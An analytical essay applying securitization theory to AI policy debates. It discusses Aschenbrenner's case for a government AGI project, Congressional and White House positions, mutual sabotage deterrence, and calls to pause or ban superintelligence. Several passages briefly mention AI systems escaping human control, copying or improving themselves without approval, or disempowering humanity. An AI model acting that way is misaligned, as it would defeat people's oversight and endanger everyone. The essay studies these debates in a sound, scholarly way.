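# The securitization of artificial intelligence and the move to exceptional politics

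## What securitization theory claims

Securitization is the process by which people come to see an issue as a threat to survival and accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Ole Wæver, then a researcher at Copenhagen's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, sketched the idea in a 1989 working paper. He and his colleagues Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in a 1998 book, and other scholars now call the group the Copenhagen School. According to Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, researchers have since applied the theory mostly to migration, religion, the environment and health.

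Artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent case. Officials in the United States have increasingly described AI as a matter of national security, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, link that description to the role that the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency now play in overseeing it. Other people describe AI as a danger to humanity. Still others want legislatures, regulators and courts to handle it much as they handle any other technology. The choice affects who gets to act and under what limits. Ordinary politics means making decisions through public debate, legislation, regulation and judicial review. Exceptional measures suspend, bypass or break the rules of ordinary politics in the name of survival. Securitization theory is an account of how a society moves from ordinary politics to exceptional measures.

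### Security as a speech act

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) disputed two assumptions common in 1980s writing on security, that threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to act rather than to describe. When a couple say "I do" at their wedding, they marry by saying it. Wæver treated the word "security" the same way. A representative of the state who calls some development a security problem moves it into a separate category, and by doing so claims a special right to use whatever means will block it.

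For Wæver, security problems differ from others because they take priority. He defines a security problem as one that could undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". If the state stops existing as a sovereign unit, its policy on schools or pensions no longer matters. He took the model from war, where each side uses everything it has because the loser must submit. An economic or environmental problem can take on the same structure once someone describes it as a comparable test of survival.

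In 1995 Wæver attributed the power to securitize almost entirely to elites. He wrote that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and he saw no easy way to stop them from doing this for their own benefit. His main example was communist Central and Eastern Europe, where governments tied public order to the survival of the system and regarded almost any contact with Western society as potentially dangerous.

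Wæver took his example of failure from the same region. In earlier crises, a new leader had called the elite back to order and the elite had followed. In 1989 nobody wanted to do this, and the regimes collapsed from the centre. Wæver concluded more generally that a speaker who invokes security raises the stakes and risks some real authority, because the act may not work.

### The parts of the theory

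*Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) presents security as a particular type of politics that can arise in a wide range of issues. *Key Concept* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2025) summarises the scheme, in which an issue is non-political, political or securitized at any given moment. Governments and publics ignore non-political issues and argue over political issues within the usual procedures. Securitized issues are handled outside those procedures, or at least a relevant group of people has agreed that they may be. An issue can be securitized while a more harmful one is not. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments securitized terrorism after 11 September 2001.

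In securitization theory, the securitizing actor is the person or body that declares something to be under threat, such as a minister, a government, or sometimes a lobby or pressure group. The referent object is the thing said to be under threat and to have a claim to survive. It is usually a state or nation, but it can be an industry, a religious community or an animal species. The audience is the group whose acceptance is needed for an exceptional measure, such as voters, a legislature, courts or officials.

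A securitizing move is a statement that presents something as a threat to the survival of a referent object. It succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it, and many moves fail. Buzan and Wæver emphasize this shared acceptance in a later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), in which securitization constructs "an intersubjective understanding" within a political community that something is an existential threat. "Intersubjective" here means that the understanding consists of what people jointly take to be true.

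The Copenhagen School calls the circumstances that make acceptance more likely facilitating conditions. Baele and Thomson include a favourable setting and the speaker's legitimacy among them. A defence minister who warns of invasion while a neighbouring army is massing at the border has both. The kind of danger also matters. Following Buzan, Wæver attributed the long dominance of military threats to how quickly they emerge and the outrage at unfair play they provoke. The speaker also needs the means to act. A government that wants to crush unrest needs a repressive apparatus, a loyal core to run it, and enough legitimacy to use it without swelling the opposition.

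The 1998 book is less clear on whether an exceptional measure has to follow. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, found passages that point both ways. One lists emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of securitization. Another does not require anyone to adopt an emergency measure, so long as someone has argued that the threat is existential. Floyd reconciles the passages by saying that acceptance by the audience brings a securitization into existence and extraordinary measures complete it. This distinction matters because a public can agree that a threat is existential while its government continues to legislate in the usual way.

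### Four questions to put to any case

Four questions follow from the 1998 definition, although Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not publish them in this form.

1. Does someone claim that a referent object faces a threat to its survival?
2. Does that person or body demand an exceptional measure?
3. Does the relevant audience accept the claim and the demand?
4. Does anyone then suspend, bypass or break a rule of ordinary politics?

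If the answers to the first two questions are yes, there is a full securitizing move, and if the third is also yes, the move has become a securitization. The fourth answer shows whether exceptional politics has begun. It can be yes even when the third is no, for instance when an executive acts first and seeks consent later.

The Covid-19 pandemic, which Baele and Thomson treat as close to a textbook case, shows how the questions apply in practice. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France to be "at war" and called his measures necessary for the security of the nation. Boris Johnson spoke the same week of a "national fight back". Both were claiming a mortal threat to the nation and its citizens, the referent objects. Johnson demanded exceptional measures just as openly, telling the British public that the virus warranted steps without precedent since the Second World War.

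Acceptance is harder to establish. The critics whom Baele and Thomson describe asked for more parliamentary scrutiny, more proportionality and less intrusion on individual freedom. They mostly disputed how far the measures went, which suggests that the claim of danger had been accepted, though a vote or a poll would be firmer evidence. The answer to the fourth question is fairly plain, because leaders used executive power to impose curfews and lockdowns that governments would not normally attempt in peacetime. Sweden's leaders faced the same virus but largely avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility, so the answer to the first question is different there.

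### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The four questions detect only one way of talking about danger. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that politicians and officials often discuss climate change in terms of risk, and that talk of risk follows a different logic from talk of threat. Threats cause harm directly, and people who speak of them want to stop them. Risks are the conditions that make harm possible. These conditions rarely go away, so people who speak of risks want long-term precaution.

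Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells group these two ways of speaking with a third, ordinary politics, in a scheme adapted from Rhinard and colleagues (2024). They call each one a "grammar", meaning a pattern that links a description of a problem to a kind of action.

| Grammar | What it describes | What it demands | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat framing | A direct danger to the survival of something valued, often from a named adversary | Urgent defence | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and action free of the usual constraints |
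| Risk framing | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Continuing precaution and regulation, with margins of safety |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that people can measure, adjust and govern | The most useful balance among competing goods | Trade-offs with other goods |

A flooding river can be treated in all three ways. A mayor uses threat framing when he says the water will destroy the town tonight and orders people out of their homes. An engineer uses risk framing when she points to decades of building on the flood plain and asks for stricter planning rules. A council is doing ordinary politics when it weighs the cost of a flood wall against that of a new school.

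Scholars disagree on whether risk framing is part of securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as a second form of securitization, whereas Corry treats it as distinct, with its own advantages and dangers. Floyd objects that Corry's separation lets the analyst decide who is "doing" security and who is "doing" risk, whatever the practitioners themselves think. Officials who take only routine precautions may well regard them as security policy. Her point is fair as a description of officials. But for judging whether the rules of democratic decision-making have given way, a policy's effect on those rules matters more than what officials call it, and Corry's separation keeps attention on that effect. It does not remove a darker worry, held by some of the writers he was answering, that talk of merely possible dangers can make exceptional measures permanent because nobody can ever declare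 a possibility over.

### Security made by routine

A second, deeper revision drops the dramatic speech altogether. Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans lead what Croft, in *European non traditional security theory*, calls insecuritization theory. Both worked on migration into Europe, where much of what matters happens in offices. Border agencies put up fences, and officials connect police databases to non-police ones. Professionals from different countries agree on common procedures, and governments set up specialist bodies that then need work to do. Baele and Thomson describe how such practices introduce security measures without any securitizing move, and also quietly lead the public to think of migrants as a danger.

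Balzacq (2005) made a related case against the speech-act view. He argued that speakers in real situations often break the rules that Austin's theory sets for them, above all the rule that they should be sincere. His later definition of securitization includes metaphors, policy tools, images, stereotypes and emotions along with speeches, all of which an actor can use to persuade an audience that it is critically vulnerable. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, combine the study of speech with an "analytics of government", a term from scholars who follow the philosopher Michel Foucault. It means close attention to how officials see a problem, what expertise they apply to it, and what techniques they use to act on it.

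Wæver responded to this line of work by asking how an observer can recognise security if it no longer has a fixed form. Huysmans had described "little security nothings", routine procedures that each look trivial but add up to a security policy, and Wæver asked what made them security at all. According to Floyd, Wæver also conceded that a drift from open emergency to quiet management challenges his theory. The dispute continues. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes a field divided between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations. He sides with the philosophical one and argues that it can account for context without giving up the speech act.

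Anyone using the four questions can therefore miss cases. An issue may pass to security agencies over several years without anyone giving a speech about survival, and the answer to each of the first three questions would be no. An observer can still catch such a case with the fourth question by looking at what the agencies do, even when the paperwork is dull.

### Scaling up, and coming back down

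Nations are the usual referent objects, and securitization on behalf of a state or nation is called national securitization. In 1995 Wæver thought this was the only kind that made sense. "The concept of security refers to the state," he wrote, and he regarded phrases such as "global security" as unclear. He also doubted that environmental damage should be treated as a security problem, because security has traditionally been a contest of wills, in which one actor tries to override another, and no one sets out to pollute. Calling pollution a security problem also tends to make it the responsibility of the state, which habitually thinks in terms of threat and defence.

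By 2009, Wæver and Buzan had extended the theory to cases where the referent object is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole, which they call macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain that a global danger becomes the central one, and lower-level securitizations are organized around it. National and global appeals can coexist in this structure, but they can also conflict, because a state competing with its rivals may resist the coordination that a common danger requires. Sears has studied this problem in historical cases.

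Desecuritization is the return of an issue from exceptional handling to ordinary politics. The 1998 book, as quoted by Baele and Thomson, describes it as a shift "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining processes" of politics. The book favors it over securitization as a long-term aim. Wæver had earlier expressed the same preference in the slogan "less security, more politics!" and illustrated it with Willy Brandt's Ostpolitik. Under this policy in the 1970s, West Germany accepted the existing borders and regimes in the East in order to change them later. Once the eastern governments felt less threatened, they had fewer excuses to treat every contact with the West as subversion. Wæver thought this softening helped prepare the way for the changes of 1989 but did not itself cause them.

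The case for desecuritization rests partly on how securitization changes the handling of a problem. In work on HIV/AIDS reviewed by Baele and Thomson, Stefan Elbe credits the security label with raising awareness and funding. But he also finds that it favoured national responses over international cooperation and shifted the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Wæver warned that people cannot remove an issue from the security category by talking about it in terms of security, even critically, because doing so keeps it there.

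### Carl Schmitt and the exception

The idea of exceptional politics has an older and more troubling source in the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. In Floyd's account of Schmitt, the executive has inherent authority to decide both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Michael Williams argued in 2003 that this thinking is plainly present in securitization theory. In that theory, the securitizing actor is most effective when it acts outside rules that would otherwise bind it and appears legitimate in doing so. Wæver's 1995 chapter comes very close to Schmitt in places, especially in the claim that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one.

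The Copenhagen School differs from Schmitt in two ways. Schmitt's sovereign decides alone, while the securitizing actor in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 book has to persuade an audience and may fail. Schmitt also offered a doctrine of how sovereignty ought to work, whereas Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe much the same mechanism and mostly want less of it. Critical Legal Thinking calls their theory "an inverted and critical take" on Schmitt.

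The first departure from Schmitt is less clear than it appears. Stritzel has complained that the theory has two centres of gravity, both in the speaker's words, which supposedly create the security problem by themselves, and in the social process by which an audience is persuaded. The theory returns to Schmitt's position if the words are enough, but if the audience decides, the speech act is only the first step. The 1998 wording, on which an issue is securitized only when the audience accepts it, favours the second reading, and the four questions are based on that reading.

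### Objections and replies

Critics have objected most strongly to the theory's treatment of the audience, because the theory depends so much on it and the 1998 book defines it only as the people whom the securitizing actor is trying to convince. Wæver himself has agreed that the term needs a better definition. The book also gives no usable test of whether the audience has accepted a claim. In the book, the claim must "gain enough resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, but nobody has specified how much resonance that takes.

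In their review, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka refine the idea of the audience in two useful ways. They propose looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act, and they adopt Paul Roe's distinction between moral and formal support. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public but won the formal agreement of Parliament, and the war went ahead. Floyd would rather drop the sanctioning audience altogether. In her analysis, a securitizing move is a warning to an aggressor or a promise to protect someone, and its audience is whoever the speaker is addressing. If an aggressor accepts the warning and backs down, no measure is needed, which is the reverse of what the theory leads one to expect. Her point about speech acts is clever, but it leaves no way to ask who consented, so the enabling audience is the better tool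 for studying consent. The theory is harder to apply to authoritarian states, and Juha Vuori had to adapt both the audience and the idea of exceptional politics when he applied it to China.

It is also difficult to measure how exceptional a response is. Barack Obama's speech on Ebola in September 2014 called the epidemic a potential threat to global security and announced a military command centre in Liberia. Baele and Thomson treat it as a clear case of securitization with extraordinary, militaristic measures. Yet Obama compared the deployment to the American response to the earthquake in Haiti, and it is hard to name a rule of ordinary politics that he broke.

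Floyd offers a legal test for liberal democracies. A measure is exceptional if it takes the form of a new law or new emergency powers permissible only because of the threat, or if a state applies its existing security apparatus or emergency legislation to a new kind of issue. Anything possible under existing non-emergency law is unexceptional. The test is workable but generous, because a legislature that passes a statute after full debate has followed the rules of ordinary politics, even if the statute gives the executive emergency powers, meaning legal powers that it gains by declaring or finding an emergency. The break with those rules may come later, when the executive uses the powers, or in the legislature itself, since Roe has shown that fast-tracking a bill can be part of extraordinary politics. In her own revision of the theory, Floyd drops the requirement that measures be exceptional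 and asks only whether the speaker, having named a threat, changes behaviour and justifies the change by that threat. This covers far more of what governments do, but it cannot replace the fourth question because it counts a modest new regulation and a suspension of civil liberties as the same kind of success.

Critics also complain that the theory offers little help in judging whether a threat is real. Mainstream security scholars have said that it does not take dangers to nations seriously enough, and some writers on climate change think their subject is grave enough to deserve securitization. The usual reply is that whether a threat is real and how people come to accept it as one are separate questions. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stockpile of weapons of mass destruction, and a researcher can study how he did it without first settling whether the weapons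 existed. Wæver went further and denied that anyone can define a people's true security apart from what elites say in its name.

That answer is reasonable for a sociologist, but it is little help to a citizen who has to decide whether to accept a claim. Floyd responded with the notion of an objective existential threat, one that endangers the survival of an actor or an order whether or not anyone has noticed. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* applies the notion to large-scale climatic change, and Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) sets out criteria for when securitization is justified. The notion is easiest to apply when the damage is already measurable. When most of the damage lies in the future, the speaker, the audience and the analyst all have to rely on forecasts.

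## The case for treating AI as a matter of national survival

The best-known argument for treating AI as a matter of national survival comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, by about 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year, a runaway process known as an intelligence explosion. This would produce superintelligence, or AI far smarter than any human, by 2030. From this forecast, Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States government would have to take charge of building superintelligence.

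### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts with the military advantage AI could bring. In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. The American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argues that a billion automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could prove just as decisive. He thinks the leader could even find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

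The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. It shows that a lead of decades can decide a conventional war, but an army still has to test a new weapon, manufacture it and learn to use it. Aschenbrenner admits that these steps could cause delays, but he makes the further prediction that robot factories will speed up production.

He then argues that China could catch up. He acknowledges that the best Chinese models of 2024 were at most comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and that American export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips. But China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it could probably power larger data centres, and it could steal whatever research it lacked. He also grants that nobody outside China knew how many good chips its factories could make.

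The argument depends heavily on the fear of theft, to which Aschenbrenner devotes a separate essay, *Lock Down the Labs*. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief who copies the file has the whole model. The research methods behind it are even easier to steal, because an insider could explain the essentials in an hour. Aschenbrenner reports that Google DeepMind, possibly the most secure of the laboratories, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would keep out a country like North Korea and level 4 would give some chance against the most capable states. He also cites an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project could reduce the probability to single digits.

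The public evidence that AI laboratories have weak security is better than the public evidence that China has stolen from them. Aschenbrenner could point to the arrest of a Chinese national over AI code stolen from Google. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), another call to secure the laboratories against China, asserts that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading ones. In 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to supplant American leadership but did not say that a state was behind it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

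Aschenbrenner's remedy is a government-led effort that he calls *The Project*. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which need not mean nationalisation. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

He also regards this as the more democratic choice. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces, so he thinks the radical proposal is to leave the most powerful weapon ever made to a private chief executive. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, but the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is probably the strongest part of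 his case, because it would still have force if he were wrong about China.

### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress in official form five months later, in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, released its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its top recommendation, which The Washington Times (2024) quoted, was that lawmakers set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. According to MeriTalk, the Commission made 32 recommendations and proposed a role for the Pentagon in the AGI programme.

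The Commission judged the United States and China to be "neck and neck", but its evidence for a close race was fairly general. The sentence The Decoder quotes in *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* is about critical and emerging technologies as a group, with each country ahead in some of them, so it does not establish that China was close to AGI.

The Commission also worked within ordinary politics, since it published its recommendation and asked Congress to fund the programme. Any break with ordinary politics would come later and would depend on how much of the programme Congress and the public could see. Most members of Congress did not know about the first Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice president. Aschenbrenner mentions this in a footnote, advises against repeating that secrecy, and suggests that the Senate should confirm a new project's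 key officials.

### A foreign rival or the technology itself

Aschenbrenner and the Commission both treat China as the main threat and ask for speed. Officials in Donald Trump's administration made a looser version of the same argument in the autumn of 2026. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a series of September posts reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, said in an interview covered in The Standard's *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* that "the risk of not being first is high." He argued that coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries, while coming first would make those dangers easier to address.

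These statements stop short of a full securitizing move because they invoke a foreign danger without openly asking for an exceptional measure. Asianet Newsable reported that Clayton told CNBC superintelligence "is a national security issue" and said in the same interview that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. His task force is chartered to improve the government's response "under existing authorities". The appeal to national security therefore serves mainly as a reason not to slow the industry down. Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART" president is closer to exceptional politics, since it relies on one person's judgement where others want rules.

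Trump and Aschenbrenner also want a lead for different reasons. Aschenbrenner wants one so that the United States can use some of it, for example to delay the next stage of development for six months if safety tests look doubtful. Trump said that America had "a very big lead" and would keep it, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. If the lead is that big, then by Aschenbrenner's reasoning the United States has room to slow down.

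The second version of the argument is that AI could harm the country if the wrong people control it or if nobody does. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton had urged Democrats to treat AI as an acute national security crisis. That phrase is the newspaper's, and its quotes from the two are milder. At a party fundraiser, Obama asked for "a very public conversation" about a technology that was moving fast in private hands and could become dangerous. Clinton wanted an AI commission "on warp speed", an allusion to the federal programme that sped up the Covid-19 vaccine, as well as sensible regulation and a plan to enlist China. Neither asked to suspend the normal rules. In the terms of the previous section, this is mostly risk framing, with some urgency.

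In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (2025) make the second version of the case more forcefully. They name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security. They believe that letting AI research run itself at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards. They also worry that officials who fear falling behind might accept a chance of catastrophe above ten per cent. By comparison, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

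| Speaker | Referent object | Threat | Measure demanded | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The United States and its democratic allies | China reaching superintelligence first, perhaps with stolen research | A secure, government-led project | Security officials, Congress and AI researchers |
| The Commission | The United States | China getting ahead in AGI | A publicly funded crash programme | Congress |
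| Trump and Clayton | The United States and its lead in AI | Foreign rivals, above all China | Fast development with few new rules | Voters, investors and the AI industry |
| Obama and Clinton | The American public, by implication | Dangerous technology moving fast in private hands | Public debate, a rapid commission, regulation and talks with China | Democrats, voters and the federal government |
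| Hendrycks and colleagues | States, and in places humanity | A rival's monopoly, terrorism and loss of control | Deterrence, chip controls and stronger domestic industry | National-security policymakers |

### Why ordinary lawmaking seems inadequate

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner says that regulation may suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but that an intelligence explosion would be "more like fighting a war". He imagines officials in the middle of such an explosion with ambiguous safety measurements, which a three-month delay might resolve. Then they receive an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He argues that no regulator could write a standard in advance for deciding whether to delay, and no bureaucracy could decide in time. Someone with clear authority would have to choose within days, with poor information.

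His favourite precedent, the American response to Covid-19, complicates the point about speed. In early 2020 he watched officials dismiss the virus, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. He uses the episode to predict that Washington will react to AI late and then dramatically, but it also shows that a legislature can act quickly once its members are frightened. His main doubt is whether ordinary procedures could run the project from week to week, and a fast appropriation doesn't settle that.

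Aschenbrenner also objects to openness. If an hour's conversation can reveal a breakthrough, a public hearing or an open research seminar becomes a security problem. He would have researchers work in sealed government facilities under constant monitoring, with strict vetting and less freedom to leave. These measures would heavily restrict people who now work for private companies and deprive outsiders of the information they need to challenge the project's decisions. He keeps a role for Congress but says little about how its members would judge work that hardly anyone may discuss.

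Clinton objected to partisan paralysis, which a faster commission might fix without reducing public debate. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, yet he also wanted to handle AI as the country had handled earlier technologies. Only Aschenbrenner makes a sustained argument that the normal political process could not handle AI, and his argument depends on his timeline. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If the change takes decades, regulation becomes an option again, by Aschenbrenner's own concession about slower worlds.

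### Whether describing a race helps to create it

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) uses securitization theory to argue that Aschenbrenner's essays make the danger they describe more likely. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim, that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, descriptive. Deogin considers it a securitizing move, with the United States as the referent object and China as the threat. On this view, once officials believe that survival depends on supremacy in AI, they will race even if no real competitor exists. Deogin counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". More broadly, Deogin fears, drawing on historical work by Sears, that national appeals crowd out cooperation.

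A defender of Aschenbrenner could argue that China's behaviour does not depend on his essays. He expects Chinese leaders to notice AI for the same reasons American leaders will, namely soaring revenues, enormous data centres and software that does the work of engineers. Chinese industrial espionage was also well under way before he wrote the essays. Deogin's word counts show what the essays emphasise, but not whether they changed what any government did.

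The objection still has some force against Aschenbrenner in particular. He writes that the Chinese leadership is probably not yet fully convinced of AGI's importance, so the all-out race he fears had not begun when he wrote. He also goes well beyond description, insisting that the United States "must win" and that it is time to treat AGI as an existential challenge to national security. An essay alone might not persuade Beijing, but a trillion-dollar American programme with the declared aim of reaching AGI first would be much harder to ignore.

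### Whether a bid for monopoly invites sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's national-security outlook but oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that such a project would threaten the Chinese state whether or not the Americans kept control of their system. If the Americans lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept it, they could dictate terms to China. China's leaders would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it was finished. The United States itself seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

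A state could respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with anything from spying and covert interference to cyberattacks and, in the worst case, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every power knows that its rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance, none should attempt one. They argue that this stand-off is already the default situation and could allow time for inspections and agreed limits.

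Aschenbrenner saw at least part of the problem, acknowledging in a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail* that there is a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it gets too far ahead. He wants to guard American data centres like military bases, and he would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. But this offer would come too late, because China's incentive to attack is strongest before the American lead becomes decisive. He can't easily make the offer sooner, because he thinks any earlier arms-control agreement would collapse when one side secretly raced ahead.

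Critics have also questioned whether the stand-off would hold. Several experts at RAND, an American research organisation, said that the theory rests on "optimistic assumptions", Semafor reported in *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Cloud computing spreads the work over many sites, and outsiders would struggle to judge a rival's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on each side's ability to see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns of a risk of military escalation. If laboratories became very good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike.

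These criticisms weaken the case for the stand-off as a way to keep the peace. They do less to support the case for an AI Manhattan Project, because a frightened rival can attack even if there is no stable system of deterrence, and a single national site is easier to find than work scattered across commercial data centres. Secrecy might keep China from knowing when to strike, but it might also lead China to strike a project that was years from success.

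## The case for treating AI as a threat to all humanity

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an American project that lost control of superintelligence would endanger everyone. Some scholars, scientists and politicians conclude that the referent object should be humanity, not any single nation. In securitization theory, this is an attempted macrosecuritization. Its proponents usually treat the technology itself as the threat, whereas Aschenbrenner points to China.

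### Existential security

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, gave this view a theoretical basis in a 2020 article on what he called existential security. He wrote about dangers that people create and that could destroy civilization or end the human species. He adapted the Copenhagen School's scheme to make humanity the thing to protect. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call this the first explicit attempt to define security within the study of existential risk. Until then, they write, most people in that field had assumed that security was attainable and good.

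Sears contrasted his framework with two older ones. National security protects the state, mainly from other states, and relies on armed force and deterrence. Human security, which the United Nations popularized in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger, disease and political violence. An official who thinks about AI in terms of national security will ask whether a rival will build superintelligence first. Someone who works on human security may ask who will lose their livelihood, or whom the police will wrongly arrest because of a face-recognition match. Sears's framework raises the question of whether anyone can build superintelligence without endangering everyone, and it might lead to the conclusion that nobody should try.

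He thought both older frameworks were too narrow for the problem. People can now do damage on a planetary scale, but the institutions that protect them are still mostly national. He also thought national security could make matters worse, because a weapon that makes one state feel safer may increase the danger for everyone.

### What the public statements ask for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

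The statement is only half of a securitizing move, because the signatories claimed a threat to survival but did not demand an exceptional measure, or any particular measure at all. A global priority could mean a research budget, a treaty or a ban. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't show which was meant, since governments have responded to those dangers with vaccine research and routine inspections as well as with lockdowns and secrecy. Because the Center left out the remedy, people who would have disagreed about it could sign the same sentence.

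Who signed the statement may matter more than its wording. Deogin argues that AI companies will find it harder to play down the danger than oil companies did with climate change, because they have publicly acknowledged that their own products could endanger humanity. That may be true of the companies, but their acknowledgement does not bind politicians, and Trump has since called the idea a hoax.

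Other statements do name a measure, and an earlier bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, for a moratorium on new AI data centres, quotes two of them. The signatories of a 2023 open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Hinton, Bengio and others later called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". These are drastic demands, but the signatories do not ask a government to bypass its legislature in either passage. Lifting the prohibition would also depend partly on public consent, which is not true of many emergency measures.

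The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced more detailed proposals. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants asked governments to register powerful models and require independent audits of their developers. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September they called AI safety a global public good and urged states to prepare jointly for emergencies.

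Most of this is ordinary regulation on an international scale. Governments already register and audit drugs, aircraft and banks. The Oxford group also wanted the crossing of certain red lines to trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, which is closer to an emergency power. If a legislature sets the conditions for a shutdown in advance and a court can review the decision, the power resembles an order to ground an unsafe aircraft, but an official who invented it in the middle of a crisis would be stepping outside ordinary politics.

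The title of the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* suggests a milder aim than a pause or a prohibition. But controlling the speed of development can also involve either normal or exceptional politics. Congress would be using ordinary regulation if it required a testing period before each new release. A president who ordered a training run stopped without statutory authority would achieve much the same delay by bypassing Congress.

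### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most drastic American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026. Sanders had announced it three weeks earlier, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

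The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

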